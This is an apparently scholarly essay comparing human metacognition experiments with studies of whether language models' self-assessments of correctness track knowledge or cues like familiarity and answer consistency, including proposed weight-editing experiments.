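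A monkey could learn to decline a memory test whenever the wait has been long, much as a language model could give low scores to obscure topics. Removing the memory is a better test. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, describes experiments in which monkeys sometimes saw no picture before the test. They tended to decline these trials too, which a rule about long delays can't explain if the wait is of ordinary length. However, a trial without a picture also removes any sense of having just seen something, so a monkey that declined whenever nothing seemed familiar would also pass.

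Hampton (2009) argues that the link between judgement and knowledge is easiest to test when the experimenter controls what the subject knows. Changing a language model's weights is meant to give the experimenter that control. The table gives a counterpart for each of these experiments.

| Experiment | What differs | What stays the same | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koriat | Wrong letters recalled | Right letters recalled | Teach a false answer to a question the model can't answer |
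| Reder and Ritter | Exposure to a problem's parts | Knowledge of its answer | Teach whom Grete Stern married, then ask who taught her photography |
| Schunn and colleagues | How often the problem appears | How often its answer appears | Train on the question's text, usually without the answer |
| Hampton | Whether the memory survives | The test | Remove the fact, leaving other facts about the person |

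Koriat's comparison is the weakest of these as an experiment, because he didn't control how many wrong letters a student recalled. Researchers can do better with a language model by choosing at random which questions get a false answer.

### Source material in the prompt

Supplying knowledge in the prompt is much easier than changing weights. Kadavath and colleagues asked their largest model "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and P(IK) was 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, even though they had trained it only on questions without articles. Articles also raised the average across TriviaQA. Shorter articles raised it more, and the researchers suggest this is because the answer is easier to find in them. They also cut the longest articles off at 7,000 tokens, which may sometimes have removed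 the answer.

The trivia experiment did not test irrelevant articles, but a second experiment, on school mathematics problems, included controls. Kadavath and colleagues added either a correct solution, a wrong solution the model had written, or a solution to a different problem. Correct solutions gave the highest P(IK), and showing more of a correct solution generally raised it. Solutions to other problems lowered it. Wrong solutions gave a lower P(IK) than correct ones but still raised it somewhat, as wrong letters raised the feeling of knowing in Koriat's students.

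These controls rule out the possibility that any extra text raises P(IK). They can't show that P(IK) follows what is in the weights, because only the input changes. A fixed function of the whole prompt could give 18% without the article and 78% with it. An outsider who had never used the model could do the same by noticing that the article mentions Idaho and 2013. The result is good evidence that P(IK) reflects information in the prompt, which is useful for software that searches for documents before answering.

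### Related text, right and wrong

The short texts that Fu and colleagues put before their 1,460 trivia questions never contained the right answer. The table shows the results for each kind of text. The self-assessments come from the adapter that Fu and colleagues had trained to predict correctness.

| Text before the question | Mean self-assessment | Change | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
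| None | 0.599 | | 0.408 | |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | −0.415 | 0.424 | +0.016 |
| Related words | 0.674 | +0.075 | 0.478 | +0.070 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | −0.301 | 0.436 | +0.028 |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.677 | +0.078 | 0.510 | +0.102 |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.772 | +0.173 | 0.397 | −0.011 |

Incorrect related sentences raised self-assessment more than twice as much as correct ones did, while accuracy fell slightly. Unrelated words lowered self-assessment by 0.415, although the model answered slightly more questions correctly. In both cases, self-assessment moved in the direction one would expect if it depends on how much relevant material is available.

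Fu and colleagues emphasise the gap of 0.490 in self-assessment between related and unrelated words. Most of that gap (0.415) comes from the fall after unrelated words. Compared with the bare question, related words raised self-assessment by 0.075 and accuracy by 0.070, so the score rose about as much as it should have. The fall may have little to do with knowledge or familiarity, because a list of irrelevant words makes the prompt unlike anything in the adapter's training. Kadavath and colleagues also saw P(IK) fall after irrelevant hints.

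The comparison between correct and incorrect sentences has a different weakness, because the filter removed any text that contained the right answer but would have let through a sentence that stated a wrong one. Incorrect sentences may therefore have contained a possible answer more often than correct sentences did. The rise of 0.173 is probably an effect of having an answer available if they did, and closer to an effect of related material in general if they did not. Sorting the incorrect sentences by whether they name a possible answer would help to settle this.

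The model's own text can make its self-assessment more accurate. On 440 mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues revealed the model's reasoning in stages and asked for a self-assessment at each one. AUROC was 0.60 with the question alone, 0.74 with three quarters of the reasoning and 0.91 with all of it. The large gain in the last quarter suggests that much of the benefit comes from seeing a finished or nearly finished answer.

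### Questions the model always gets wrong

A cue should affect a model's predictions of its own correctness even on questions where the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Fu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 answers were wrong. They measured consistency on each question as the share of answers that gave the most common wrong answer.

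| Consistency | Questions | Mean self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 840 | 0.413 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 178 | 0.486 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 71 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 29 | 0.591 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 31 | 0.808 |

Self-assessment almost doubled from the first row to the last, though the model was no more successful on those questions. This agrees with what Yax and colleagues found on unfamiliar domains. But the correlation across individual questions was only 0.24, so the score must also depend on much besides consistency.

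The last row may also exaggerate the effect. When a model gives the same answer 15 times out of 16 and every one is marked wrong, the answer key may be wrong, as with Daniel Bernoulli's field of work. Such errors should be most common among the 31 questions with the highest consistency, and a high self-assessment would be justified where they occur. Checking 31 answers by hand would not take long.

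This experiment also compares different questions, so it doesn't rule out that the adapter relies on the question alone. A question with only a few plausible answers will produce more consistent replies than one that asks for a year, and the adapter could have learned from the wording to give the first kind a higher score. To show that consistency itself matters, a researcher would have to change how consistently the model answers the same question.

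Fu and colleagues also note that, in both the consistency and the context experiments, they tested only the self-assessment they had trained, not the original model's. Training on correctness labels rewards the use of any cue that predicts correctness, so it could have created the sensitivity to cues or preserved what was already there. Running both tests on the original Qwen2.5-7B would need no further training.

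Models seem to use more than fluency when they judge a finished answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* reports that the probability of an answer's tokens didn't predict Gemma 3 27B's verdicts on its own wrong answers (AUROC 0.481), while its stated confidence did (0.737). The researchers compare the verdict to recognition, as when someone can't recall a name but can tell that a suggested one is wrong. But stated confidence was no better than token probabilities at predicting whether an answer was right (AUROC 0.74 against 0.76), and the model endorsed 68% of its wrong answers. A self-assessment made before answering has no finished answer to inspect, so it probably depends more on the simpler cues.

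### Where the judgement forms

If self-assessment is an inference from cues, one might expect it to form after the model has begun to recall the fact. Fu and colleagues' experiment with scrambled names fits this order. Earlier work had placed factual recall about a third of the way through the network. In Qwen2.5-7B, restoring the original activations best recovered the "yes" or "no" later, at layer 20 or 21 of 28. The peak stayed there under six versions of the prompt, including one that replaced "yes" and "no" with numbers, although the test used only 40 questions.

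Position in the prompt complicates this comparison. Restoring activations at the question's tokens had the most effect in early and middle layers, while the late effect appeared mainly at the tokens after the question. Almost any output should show a late effect there, because the last layers at the end of the prompt produce the reply. Recall of the fact and judgement about it may therefore be less separate than the difference in depth suggests.

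The tracing also can't distinguish familiarity from knowledge. Scrambling "Grete Stern" removes both the familiar name and the model's access to facts about her, and restoring the activations brings both back. A more informative test would replace her name with that of an equally familiar person whose spouse the model can't name.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the late signal appeared whether the model's answer was right or wrong and whether it predicted success or failure. Fu and colleagues think this suggests that the signal doesn't simply follow correctness, but they show only one to three examples of each combination. They also caution that the signal's location depends on the prompt, the tokens and the intervention, and does not establish a mechanism like the human one.

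### Whether following a cue counts as tracking

A self-assessment tracks correctness if it rises and falls with correctness, and changes by more than it does on comparison questions. This definition allows any mechanism. A car's fuel gauge may respond only to the height of a float, but it still tracks the fuel on a level road. Similarly, a model that becomes more confident because its answers have become more consistent is tracking its knowledge, provided that consistency and knowledge change together.

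A model also probably could not do anything fundamentally different. Suppose it correctly names the holder of a sporting record, and a week later someone breaks the record. The model's answer is now wrong although its weights have not changed, so no self-assessment based on the weights and the question could have reflected the new record. Correctness depends partly on the world, and a model can only estimate it from signs that its stored information is reliable, as Koriat's students had to do with their letters.

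The objection to calling this tracking is that it works only for some kinds of change. A score based on consistency can rise as the model learns true facts, but it will stay high after a convincing false edit. If someone teaches the model many false facts, the score will also get worse at ranking questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly, even though the cue works exactly as before. Users most need a warning in these cases. It therefore seems best to say which changes a self-assessment tracks, since success with newly taught true facts is little evidence of success with false ones.

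Ordinary questions rarely separate a model's consistency from its success rate. If a model correctly names Horacio Coppola in 12 of 16 answers, both are 0.75, and a score that follows one also follows the other. They differ when the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time. In Fu and colleagues' pool of 5,000 questions, only 60 (about 1%) were always answered wrong with a consistency above 0.6. This rarity helps explain why a cue can look so much like knowledge on a standard test.

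### Cases that would separate them

A researcher can create the rare cases deliberately. One way is to start with questions to which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, then edit the model so that it gives the right answer to a random half of them and a different, equally plausible wrong answer to the rest. If the model answers both groups as consistently as before and has been equally exposed to the names, any higher confidence in the right answers must come from something other than familiarity and consistency.

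Familiarity with a name needs its own test. For each of several hundred little-known people, a researcher could pick two facts the model doesn't know, such as a spouse and a teacher, and teach it one at random. The questions about the two facts contain the same name, so familiarity with the name can't raise one score more than the other. The training text should also mention the untaught relation without giving the answer, for example by saying that Grete Stern had a teacher. Otherwise, the combination of name and relation would be more familiar in the taught question.

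Even a positive result in the first experiment might come from another cue, which is how well an answer fits with other things the model has learned. True answers tend to fit well. If Coppola appears elsewhere in the training data as a photographer who worked with Stern, "Horacio Coppola" will fit better than an invented name. This fit could raise the model's self-assessment, making it sensitive to truth in a way that consistency is not. But teaching the model a set of false facts that support one another could produce the same fit, as Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents per false fact were designed to do. Comparing isolated false edits with well-supported ones would show how much of the model's apparent sensitivity to truth depends on such support.
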